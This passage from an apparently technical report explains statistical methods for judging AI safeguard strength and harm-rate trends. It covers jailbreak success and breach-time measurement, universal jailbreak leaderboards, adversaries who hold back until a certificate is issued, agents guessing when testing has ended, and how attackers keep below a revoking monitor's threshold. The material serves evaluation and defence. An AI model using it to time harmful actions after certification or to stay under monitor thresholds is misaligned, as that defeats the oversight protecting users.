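Most of the methods described so far treat harmful outputs as accidents of ordinary use. But some users work hard to get harmful outputs, and they adapt to the safeguards. They pick the systems that look easiest to break, learn from each refusal, share methods that work, and leave when a company closes their accounts. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Leaderboard* that people stopped by one model could look for another that will help them. A company may therefore see fewer attacks because a competitor's safeguards got worse.

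Attacks also come in clusters. Once someone posts a working method, thousands of people may use it on the same day. Even if a thousand of those attacks succeed, they are evidence of only one fault, and a single fix may stop them all.

### Attempts and success

Suppose a company counts attempts to get forbidden help, and how many succeed, in two successive quarters.

| | Earlier quarter | Later quarter |
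|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful outputs | 1,000 | 800 |

Harmful outputs fell by 20 percent, but each attempt became twice as likely to succeed. If the attackers are the same kind as before, the safeguard is half as strong, and it would let through 2,000 harmful outputs if the number of attempts returned to its earlier level. The change matters most to persistent attackers. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts would have had a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the earlier quarter and an 87 percent chance in the later one.

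But the mix of attackers may have changed between the quarters. Suppose that in both quarters amateurs succeed in 0.5 percent of attempts and skilled attackers in 5.5 percent. If amateurs' attempts drop from 90,000 to 28,000 while skilled attackers' attempts rise from 10,000 to 12,000, the totals match those in the table even though the safeguard has not changed.

If the company detects attempts and successes equally well in both quarters, its counts can support a claim that people obtained fewer harmful outputs, but not a claim that the safeguard became stronger or weaker. Testing the safeguard's strength requires controlling who attacks and how.

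### Fixed attacks and fresh attackers

Testers can measure a safeguard's strength in three ways, which answer different questions.

| Measure | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a fixed set of attacks | The new version resists these known attacks better | Developers fix known attacks, so the set soon becomes too easy |
| Success rate of fresh attackers with a fixed budget | The new version resists current attackers better at this level of effort | Attackers' skill and tools change between tests |
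| Breach time, the hours of skilled effort before the first success | Breaking the new version takes more work | Few testers, large variation, and some never succeed |

A fixed set of attacks allows the cleanest comparison because both versions face the same ones. On its own set of cybersecurity attacks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, a 79 percent reduction. Even if the set held only 200 requests, the 90 percent interval would put Astra's failure rate at about 13 to 32 percent of Sol's, which supports a large improvement on those attacks.

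Safeguards that block known attacks may not block new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many different forbidden requests without redesign. The search used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time. With the best attack it found, the model initially solved 10.0 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI added further protections, the model solved none of them under the same attack. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the system, in several rounds, while OpenAI fixed the problems it reported. AISI found new universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block those too, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

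Someone who tracked only the known attack would have reported complete success, while someone who tracked only whether AISI broke in would have reported no progress, although each round may have taken more work than the last. Developers should keep running old attacks to check that earlier faults have not returned, and add a new test for each version. For Astra, OpenAI combined attacks from earlier testing periods with new rounds of automated attacks.

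Timm and colleagues show how to keep a new test comparable. They combined 67 published or newly written building blocks into a space of more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 attacks at random from this space, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The table gives the results from July 2026.

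| Model | Random attacks that were universal, of 1,000 | Expert-built attacks that were universal, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The measured gap in vulnerability between two systems depends on who attacks them. Grok looks 3.5 times as vulnerable as Gemini with random attacks, but only 1.7 times as vulnerable with expert-built attacks. One person built all 500 expert attacks, so repeating the test next year with a different person could give different numbers for the same model.

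Even if none of 1,000 random attacks works, up to 0.3 percent of all possible attacks could still work, which is 300,000 in a space of 100 million. The leaderboard's test also left out methods that adjust an attack based on the model's responses. AISI's testers did not have such limits, which may be why they broke GPT-5.6's safeguards before its release while the leaderboard's attacks failed a few days after it.

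The automated grader also makes the results less certain, because it missed 23.6 percent of successful attacks when compared with human labels. At that rate, an attack that works on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent on average, below the 75 percent threshold. In biology the grader missed a third, and at that rate even an attack that always worked would usually fail to qualify. Timm and colleagues still found ten universal biological attacks against the older Grok 4.3, so the miss rate must vary from one attack to another. Even so, the fact that they found none against Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

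### Breach time when some testers never succeed

Suppose ten testers attack each version of a system separately, for up to 40 hours each. Nine break the old version, after 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 20 and 28 hours. Only four break the new one, after 10, 16, 25 and 33 hours.

For the remaining testers, the analyst knows only that the breach time is longer than 40 hours. Statisticians call such observations censored, and the usual shortcuts for analyzing them work poorly.

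| Calculation | Old version | New version | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over successful testers only | 11.3 hours | 21.0 hours | 1.9-fold |
| Failures counted as breaches at 40 hours | 14.2 hours | 32.4 hours | 2.3-fold |
| Total hours worked ÷ number of breaches | 15.8 hours | 81.0 hours | 5.1-fold |

Dropping the unsuccessful testers discards the best evidence that the new version is harder to break. The last row uses all the hours worked, which is the standard method when the chance of a breach in the next hour stays constant. The formula used for a ratio of two harm rates gives a 90 percent interval for the increase of 1.9-fold to 14-fold. Twenty testers are enough to show that the new version takes longer to break, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

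The chance of a breach may change as testers learn. The Kaplan–Meier method does not assume a constant chance. It estimates the share of testers who would still be unsuccessful after each hour. At every breach, the analyst multiplies the current share by the proportion of testers still working who did not break in at that moment. Half of the testers had broken the old version after 9 hours, while 60 percent had still not broken the new one after 40, so the new version's median breach time is more than 40 hours. The log-rank test, which compares how this share falls over time for the two versions, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002.

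The method also allows for testers who stop early. If one of the new version's testers had left after 20 hours, the first two breaches would still bring the unsuccessful share to 80 percent. The next breach would come from seven remaining testers instead of eight and lower the share to 80 × 6/7, or 69 percent. This is valid only if the reason for leaving is unrelated to the tester's progress. If people give up because they are getting nowhere, those who stay are the most likely to succeed, and the safeguard looks weaker than it is. Everyone should therefore work to the same time limit.

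If no tester breaks the safeguards, the results give only a lower bound on the average time a breach takes. For example, if ten testers each work 40 hours without success, that average is above 400 ÷ 3, or about 133 hours, with 95 percent confidence, assuming the chance of a breach stays constant over time. Testing then can't show that the next version is an improvement unless its testers work much longer.

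This limit affected Timm and colleagues' estimate of what an attacker with their tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. They multiplied the price of an attempt by the number of attempts needed to test each attack and the number of attacks tried before one succeeded. They also corrected for near-duplicates, since a search is more likely to miss ten variations of one idea than ten different weaknesses. For cybersecurity, the estimate was $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

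Where no attack worked, the researchers reported "more than $14,200", as they did for Claude and GPT in all five areas and for Grok and Gemini in biology. This figure reflects how many attacks they tried, not how strong each safeguard is, and ten times as many failed attacks would have raised it tenfold. Two versions that both score "more than $14,200" could therefore have equally strong safeguards or very different ones.

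The cost estimates also depend on the assumed attacker. An attacker who tries each attack on a few requests before testing it fully would typically pay about $390 to break Gemini, while one who tests every attack fully would pay about $3,300. The four models stayed in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, but a company that changed the setting between reports could change the estimated cost eightfold without changing the model.

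### Keeping the testers comparable

The time testers take to break a safeguard can depend as much on their skill, tools and access as on the safeguard itself. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let outside testers see the reasoning of the monitor that blocks dangerous answers and gave them immediate feedback from its classifiers. Real attackers have neither, so the testers probably broke the safeguards sooner than equally skilled outsiders would. OpenAI also notes that its outside teams build up knowledge over many releases. A team that has attacked five earlier versions will usually break the sixth faster than a new team would.

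Attack tools also improve. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so times measured before it are hard to compare with times measured after it.

One solution is to test the old version again. Suppose testers needed 8 hours to break it in 2025. In 2026, testers with better tools break the new version in 6 hours, which looks like a 25 percent decline, but they need only 2 hours to break the old one. The new safeguard takes three times as long to break with the same tools, which supports the claim that it improved. If real attackers also have the new tools, though, the drop from 8 hours to 6 refutes a claim that the system is harder to break than it was a year ago.

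The company should assign testers to the versions at random and give them all the same access, instructions and time limit. If each tester attacks both versions, half should start with the old version and half with the new, because an attack that works on one may also work on the other. The company should treat methods published since the old version's release separately, because a tester can find one in minutes, and that is little evidence of how hard the old version was to break when people were using it.

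### The 40-fold increase in breach time

The best-known evidence of progress comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI asked expert testers to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The testers needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, such as monitors that check conversations as they happen, and to faster fixes for known vulnerabilities.

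If each figure is a single breach time and the chance of a breach per hour is constant, the 90 percent interval for the increase runs from about 2-fold to 800-fold. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the later system was harder for AISI's experts to break, but "40-fold" is a very rough estimate of how much harder. Davies (2025), the head of the team that did the testing, also calls breach time "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

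The interval does not account for two other problems. Part of the increase reflects luck, because the testers broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public but had to develop a new one for the later system. AISI also chose which pair of systems to show, and it says progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on the systems and kinds of misuse measured.

AISI does not name the two systems, so the comparison is not evidence that any one company's product improved. Two systems are also too few to show a trend, which would take several systems tested in the same way. Seven hours is less than a working day for a skilled attacker, although AISI expects a novice would need far longer. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

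Protection also varied widely across kinds of harm and across companies. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The newest models from different companies took anywhere from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Averaging over categories of harm would hide the weak ones. If the biological breach time doubled to 10 hours while the other stayed at 10 minutes, the average would rise from about 2.6 to 5.1 hours, with no added protection against the other harms. A report should give each category separately and highlight the weakest.

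Safeguards can also improve in one area while weakening in others. Timm and colleagues' expert-built attacks produced ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the number of universal jailbreaks in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that models' scores on a science test explained only about 10 percent of the differences in their robustness. AISI attributes stronger safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

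AISI's results for GPT-5.6 show that testers could still break a heavily defended system in mid-2026, but not whether the 40-fold trend continued or reversed. The tests covered cyberattacks rather than biology, the testers had unusual access, and "often within hours" is too vague to compare with seven hours.

### An adversary who waits for the certificate

All these tests assume that attackers try their hardest during testing. An adversary could instead wait until the system passes before attacking, much as the software in some diesel cars limited emissions only during official tests. Singh (2026) calculated how much harm this strategy allows in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

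Suppose an evaluator watches a system and at some point issues a certificate. Write S for the number of uses before an unattacked system would get the certificate, n for the total number of uses, and v for the probability of a harmful event in each use under attack. The waiting adversary then causes, on average,

expected harmful events after certification = v × E[(n − S)₊]

Here E means the average over possible values of S, and (n − S)₊ is the number of uses left after certification, or zero if none are left. If the certificate always comes after 200,000 of a million uses and v is 1 percent, the formula gives 8,000 harmful events. An unattacked system with a rate of p = 1 in 10,000 would cause 80 over the same 800,000 uses, so the expected excess is 7,920. In general, the expected excess is (v − p) × E[(n − S)₊].

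The result requires four conditions:

- Before certification, everything the evaluator can observe has the same probabilities as it would without an adversary.
- The adversary can see that the system has been certified before acting.
- Nobody inspects the system afterwards or can withdraw the certificate.
- The adversary still has access and can keep the harm rate at v.

Until certification, the evaluator has the same information whether or not an adversary is present, so the certificate comes at the same time either way. Every later use adds v − p expected harmful events.

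Delaying the certificate reduces the harm within a fixed period, but it doesn't help if certification opens a new period of use. If a certificate permits H further uses, and an unattacked system gets one with probability at least 1 − γ, the expected excess is at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

With a million further uses, the same rates and a 95 percent chance of certification, this is about 9,400 events. A stricter test would lower this figure only if it also certified fewer good systems. In one of Singh's robot simulations, ruling out a rise of one percentage point in the event rate would take about 22,900 trials on average, compared with the 40 allotted. Running that many trials would support a much stronger claim about the test period, but no claim about later use.

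Singh tested the calculation on a simulated banking assistant in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools. Each of 48 assessments ended in a certificate. The same system then continued for four tasks with an active adversary and four without. There were 96 security violations in the 192 tasks with an active adversary and none in the 191 completed tasks without one, where one other task timed out. Counting the timeout as a violation, the adversary caused 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95 percent interval from 1.67 to 2.29.

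Keeping the certificate secret may not be enough. In another experiment, a language model acting as the adversary saw only a signal of whether the assessment had ended, which was correct 80 percent of the time. Its average estimate of the probability that the assessment had ended was 0.07 beforehand and 0.74 afterwards. It committed 2.07 violations per eight tasks with this signal, compared with 1.41 with a meaningless one. But when Singh filled in missing outcomes in the least favourable way, the increase was only 0.28 and the interval included zero. The experiment is good evidence that an adversary can guess when a test has ended, much as some models recognise evaluations. It is weaker evidence of how much harm follows.

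### Monitoring with the power to revoke

Singh then added a monitor that watched the system during use and stopped it permanently once there was strong enough evidence of a raised harm rate. The monitor was an e-process with bets spread over many possible higher rates. The adversary knew the monitor's rule and could see its current value. The table gives averages over 48 deployments of 24 tasks each.

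| | No monitoring | Monitoring with revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks carried out | 24.00 | 12.21 |
| Violations | 12.00 | 3.81 |
| Violations per task carried out | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Violations fell by 68 percent, but the number of tasks carried out also fell by nearly half. At the old rate of 0.50 violations per task, the 12.21 tasks carried out would have produced about 6.1 violations. So about 5.9 of the 8.2 avoided violations came from stopping the system early. The other 2.3 came from a lower rate while it ran, perhaps because the adversary held back to avoid an alarm. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 attacked deployments. It stopped none of the 48 unattacked ones, which is compatible with a false-alarm risk of up to 6 percent.

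A monitor that tested for only one higher harm rate allowed 4.71 violations. Its weakness grows with time, because an adversary who keeps the harm rate slightly above normal may never trigger it. Slow deterioration can go undetected in a similar way when the baseline moves.

With the mixture of bets, the number of harmful events above a chosen reference rate p₀ can never exceed

√(½ × H × (ln(H ÷ α) + (1 − p₀) ÷ (4p₀))) + 1

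where α is the permitted risk of a false alarm. With a reference rate of 20 percent and α at 5 percent, the limit is about 260 events in 10,000 uses and about 3,000 in a million. The number of uses grows a hundredfold but the limit only about twelvefold. Without monitoring, an adversary who raised the rate to 50 percent would cause 3,000 extra events in 10,000 uses and 300,000 in a million.

The formula guarantees almost nothing for rare harms. With a reference rate of 1 in 10,000, it allows about 35,000 extra harmful events in a million uses. If the rate jumped to 1 percent, the monitor would react much faster than this limit suggests, usually raising an alarm by the third harmful event. However, that calculation applies to only one kind of attack, while the formula covers every strategy.

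The guarantee also assumes that the monitor sees every harmful event and that the normal rate never rises above the reference. If reviewers check only a random share s of outputs and withdraw the certificate after finding k harmful ones, the average number of harmful outputs before withdrawal is about

k ÷ (s × sensitivity)

If reviewers check 1 percent of outputs, detect 80 percent of the harmful ones they check, and stop at the third finding, about 375 harmful outputs will occur first. Reducing this to 50 would require checking 7.5 percent. The adversary must also be unable to tell which outputs reviewers will check.

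An expiry date alone does little against an adversary who can wait, because the adversary can stop attacking during every renewal test. Ten certificates that each cover 100,000 uses allow as much harm as one that covers a million. Expiry is still useful for outdated evidence, so a robustness certificate should expire when the developer changes the system or a new attack method appears.

To limit a waiting adversary, the certificate should remain valid only while someone inspects a random sample of real use. The threshold for withdrawing it should be fixed in advance, and a named person should have the authority to withdraw it. After withdrawal, the system could keep running with restrictions, such as human approval for risky actions, which would preserve some of the work lost under Singh's permanent stop. If a harm is unacceptable even once, an alarm comes too late, so the company has to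 restrict what the system can do before anyone attacks it.

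## One year of data judged by every method

The methods described so far can give different results for the same system, and this invented data set shows where. A company claims that its chatbot's harm rate was at least 40 percent lower in the last quarter of a year than in the first. Each quarter, a grader labels 500,000 randomly chosen messages. The company released a new model at the end of the second quarter.

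| Invented data | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages graded | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Outputs flagged as harmful | 50 | 44 | 36 | 29 |
| Flags per 100,000 messages | 10.0 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 5.8 |

### The size of the fall

The last count divided by the first is 29 ÷ 50, or 0.58, a fall of 42 percent. The standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is √(1/50 + 1/29), or 0.233. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.58 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.233) to 0.58 × e^(1.96 × 0.233), or about 0.37 to 0.92. The whole interval lies below 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall in flags.

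The claimed 40 percent fall requires a ratio of 0.60 or less. The three-verdict rule uses the 90 percent interval, which is 0.40 to 0.85 and contains 0.60, so the claim is unresolved. A claimed fall of at least 14 percent would have passed if the company had made the claim before seeing the data. A true fall only slightly larger than the claimed one is very hard to confirm. For example, if the ratio stayed at 0.58, the company would have to grade about 64 million messages a quarter to bring the top of the interval down to 0.60.

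A trend test uses all four quarters. The analyst multiplies the quarterly counts, in order, by the weights −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and adds the results to get −35.5. If the rate were constant, this sum would average zero, with a standard deviation of √(159/4 × 5), or 14.1, where 159 is the total number of flags and 5 is the sum of the squared weights. So z is −35.5 ÷ 14.1, or about −2.5, and a value that low would occur by chance about 0.6 percent of the time.

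A curve with a constant percentage decline fits the counts closely. It falls by about 16 percent a quarter, or 42 percent from the first quarter to the last, with a 90 percent interval from 17 to 59 percent. Including the two middle quarters narrows the interval slightly but doesn't settle the claim.

### Two charts and a bet

A Shewhart chart centred on 50 has limits of 50 ± 3√50, or 28.8 and 71.2, by the formula in Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015). The last count, 29, is just above the lower limit, so the chart does not signal a change. The missing signal is weak evidence against an improvement, because even if the average had fallen to exactly 30, a single quarter's count would fall below that limit only about 40 percent of the time.

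For a downward CUSUM tuned to a fall from 50 to 30, the formula in R Documentation's *pois.cusum.crit.L0L1* gives a reference value of (50 − 30) ÷ (ln 50 − ln 30), or 39.15. Each quarter, the analyst adds 39.15 minus the count to a running sum, which resets to zero if it would go negative. Multiplying the sum by ln(50/30), or 0.511, converts it to log evidence.

The e-value comes from the same comparison. The gambler bets that the average has fallen from 50 to 30, and a quarter with x flags multiplies the gambler's money by e^20 × 0.6^x. The first quarter sets the baseline, so the betting starts in the second.

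| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 44 | 36 | 29 |
| 39.15 minus flags | −4.85 | 3.15 | 10.15 |
| CUSUM, in flags | 0 | 3.15 | 13.3 |
| CUSUM, as log evidence | 0 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Gambler's multiplier | 0.084 | 5.0 | 179 |
| E-value so far | 0.084 | 0.42 | 75 |

Whether 6.8 counts as an alarm depends on a threshold set beforehand. Knoth's *pois.cusum.crit* finds the smallest threshold that achieves the average run length the analyst wants. On the log scale, a simple and cautious choice is ln 100, or 4.6, which guarantees an average of at least 100 quarters before a false alarm if the true baseline is 50. The CUSUM passes this threshold in the fourth quarter.

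The e-value of 75 also passes the usual threshold of 20. It is smaller than e^6.8, or about 890, because the gambler lost money in the second quarter, while the CUSUM reset to zero and effectively started from the third. The 890 is not a valid e-value because its starting date depends on the data. In *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which applies e-values to monitoring deployed models, the false-alarm limit for a single e-process likewise applies from a given starting time.

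A bet on an average of 40 would have returned about 290 instead of 75. *Safe Testing* (2019) shows that any spread of bets over the alternatives is valid, so this bet would have been just as valid unless the analyst had switched to it in December.

An e-value against "still 50" does not test the 40 percent margin. To support the claim, the gambler would have to win against an average of 30. In the fourth quarter, a bet that the average had fallen from 30 to 20 would have turned $1 into 17 cents.

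### When the baseline is only 50 flags

Both the CUSUM and the e-value treat the average of 50 as known, though it is estimated from one quarter's count. If the true average had been 40 all year, the first quarter would have had a 7 percent chance of producing 50 or more flags. The gambler's money would then grow about 55-fold per quarter on average with no improvement.

The analyst can allow for this by asking how the 159 flags divide between the first quarter and the other three. If the rate never changed, each flag has a 25 percent chance of falling in the first quarter. If the average dropped from 50 to 30 straight afterwards, that chance is 50 ÷ (50 + 3 × 30), or 35.7 percent. Each flag in the first quarter therefore multiplies the money by 0.357 ÷ 0.25, or 1.43, and each later flag multiplies it by 0.643 ÷ 0.75, or 0.857:

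1.43^50 × 0.857^109 ≈ 2.8 (using unrounded multipliers)

The evidence drops from 75 to 2.8, far below the threshold of 20, partly because under this bet the whole fall should have happened by the second quarter. An analyst who had planned to compare only the first and last quarters would get about 17, also below 20.

The ordinary interval already allowed for an uncertain baseline, and it excluded 1. The e-value requires stronger evidence, which is unnecessary if the company planned in advance to run a single test at the end of the year. If it checked every quarter and would have announced success at the first good result, the ordinary interval is not valid.

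A concurrent comparison would not have depended on the first quarter. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes one such comparison, the canary test, which software engineers run before a full release. The paper develops a sequential version that compares counts of events such as errors, even when their rate varies with traffic.

### The date of the change

A changepoint search tries each possible split and measures how much two constant rates improve on one.

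| Split | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first quarter | 50.0 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| After the second quarter | 47.0 | 32.5 | 5.3 |
| After the third quarter | 43.3 | 29.0 | 4.2 |

For the second row, the gain is 2 × [94 × ln(47 ÷ 39.75) + 65 × ln(32.5 ÷ 39.75)], where 39.75 is the average of all four quarters. The best split falls at the new model's release. If the company had named that date in advance, the gain would pass the 5 percent threshold of 3.84. If the analyst found the date by searching, chance alone would produce a gain this large 5 to 6 percent of the time.

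The other two dates fit almost as well. If the rate changed once and all three dates were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it changed after the second quarter is only about one half. A steady decline, with a gain of 6.4, fits better than a single change at any of the three dates. Flags also fell from 50 to 44 before the new model existed, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

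Most of these results point to a fall, but they do not confirm it independently, because every method used the same four counts. If the counts are wrong, all the results will be wrong too. Any of the facts below could overturn the favourable reading.

### The grader changed

Suppose people check every flag by hand and find 20 false ones in each of the first two quarters but only 5 in each of the last two. Suppose also that the company switched to a better grader on the day it released the new model.

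| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 50 | 44 | 36 | 29 |
| False flags | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Confirmed harmful outputs | 30 | 24 | 31 | 24 |

The first half of the year now has 54 harmful outputs and the second half 55. The trend test gives −5.5 ÷ 11.7, or −0.47, which is no evidence of a trend. The changepoint after the second quarter came from the grader.

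However, the data do not refute the claim. The ratio of harm in the last quarter to harm in the first is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80, with a 90 percent interval from 0.51 to 1.26, so harm may have fallen by 40 percent or risen by 25 percent.

The analyst would probably have missed the grader's improvement in an ordinary check against human labels, of the kind *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, because the specificity rose only from about 0.99996 to 0.99999. Among 10,000 harmless messages, the old grader would raise 0.4 false flags on average and the new one 0.1, so both would usually look perfect. OpenAI similarly warned with its October 2025 figures that, for such rare conversations, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

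Hand checks of flags also leave out the harms the grader missed. If the old grader caught 80 percent of harmful outputs and the new one catches 60 percent, the estimated totals are 30 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5, in the first quarter and 24 ÷ 0.6, or 40, in the last. The harm rate would then have risen by 7 percent while flags fell by 42 percent. An unchanged grader can cause the same error unless its error rates are equal for both models, which Fiedler calls judge invariance.

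### The users changed

Now suppose the grader stayed the same and all the flags were correct. The company gives the first quarter's conversations to the latest model, which produces 47 harmful outputs where the original model produced 50.

On the same requests, the new model cut harm by only 6 percent. The total fell by 21 harmful outputs, and 18 of those disappeared because people asked for different things. The ratio of 47 to 50 has a 90 percent interval of about 0.67 to 1.31, treating the two counts as independent. A 40 percent reduction would be a ratio of 0.60, which is below the whole interval, so the replay refutes the claim that the model itself reduced harm by that much on those requests.

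Harmful outputs still became rarer in real use, where the count fell from 50 to 29. A company could truthfully report that fall, but it could not attribute most of the fall to the new model or expect it to last if the earlier users came back.

This reading holds only if the replay reproduces real conditions. If the replay missed a third of the harm, as Williams and colleagues found for harassment by GPT-5.2, the old model would produce only about 34 harmful outputs in a replay of its own conversations. The new model's 47 would then be an increase of about 40 percent, so the company has to run the replay on both models.

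### Attackers broke in sooner

Random samples of traffic contain few messages from skilled attackers. If these attackers send one message in a million, a sample of 500,000 messages contains an average of 0.5 from them. The quarterly counts could therefore fall while the safeguards became easier to break.

Suppose the company hires fresh testers and randomly assigns ten to each version, with the same tools. All twenty break in, taking a total of 80 hours on the first-quarter version and 30 on the latest. The average breach time drops from 8 hours to 3, a ratio of 0.375. If a tester's chance of breaking in stays constant from hour to hour, the 90 percent interval for this ratio is 0.18 to 0.78, which is entirely below 1, so the claim fails for attacks.

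The fall in ordinary harm may still be real, so the company's report should include both results. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate the risk, because the answer may be inaccurate or useless to a novice. A shorter breach time therefore shows that the safeguard got weaker, but not how much more harm will follow.

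### Whether the fall will last

The fitted decline predicts about 25 flags in the next quarter. If the rate stays where it was in the fourth quarter, the next count will probably be between 14 and 44. Because 25 falls within that range, the next count is unlikely to show whether the improvement is continuing. Even a return to the second quarter's count of 44 would be barely distinguishable from no change since the fourth quarter.

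Real harm rates often reverse direction. Williams and colleagues used the same kind of grader to measure the rates for four successive OpenAI models and found both steady falls and sudden rises.

| Harmful replies per 100,000 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
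| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |

Hateful replies fell by 53 percent from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, a larger drop than the invented company claims, but the next model reversed all of it. Disallowed sexual content fell by 24 percent after GPT-5 and then doubled. Of the nine kinds of disallowed content with published rates for all four models, only non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm fell with every release. These rates come from real use, so changes in users may explain some of the movement.

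### Methods and questions

The table gives the result of each method for the invented company. A dash means the method cannot be used to answer the question. The last three rows each use the extra facts assumed above.

| Method | Did harm fall? | By at least 40%? | Because of the model? | Under attack? | Will it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter against first | Yes, if the grader stayed the same | Unresolved | – | – | – |
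| Trend test and fitted decline | Yes, if the grader stayed the same | Unresolved | – | – | Only if the trend continues |
| Shewhart chart | No signal | – | – | – | Can reveal a large rise later |
| CUSUM | Yes, if the baseline was 50 and the grader stayed the same | – | – | – | An upward CUSUM can reveal a smaller rise later |
| E-value, baseline known | Yes, if the baseline was 50 and the grader stayed the same | Unresolved | – | – | – |
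| E-value, baseline estimated | Unresolved | – | – | – | – |
| Changepoint search | Borderline | – | Only suggests a date to investigate | – | – |
| Hand check of flags | Unresolved | Unresolved | – | – | – |
| Replay of first-quarter conversations | – | Refuted for the model alone | Mostly not | – | – |
| Fresh attackers on both versions | – | – | – | No, the safeguards got weaker | – |
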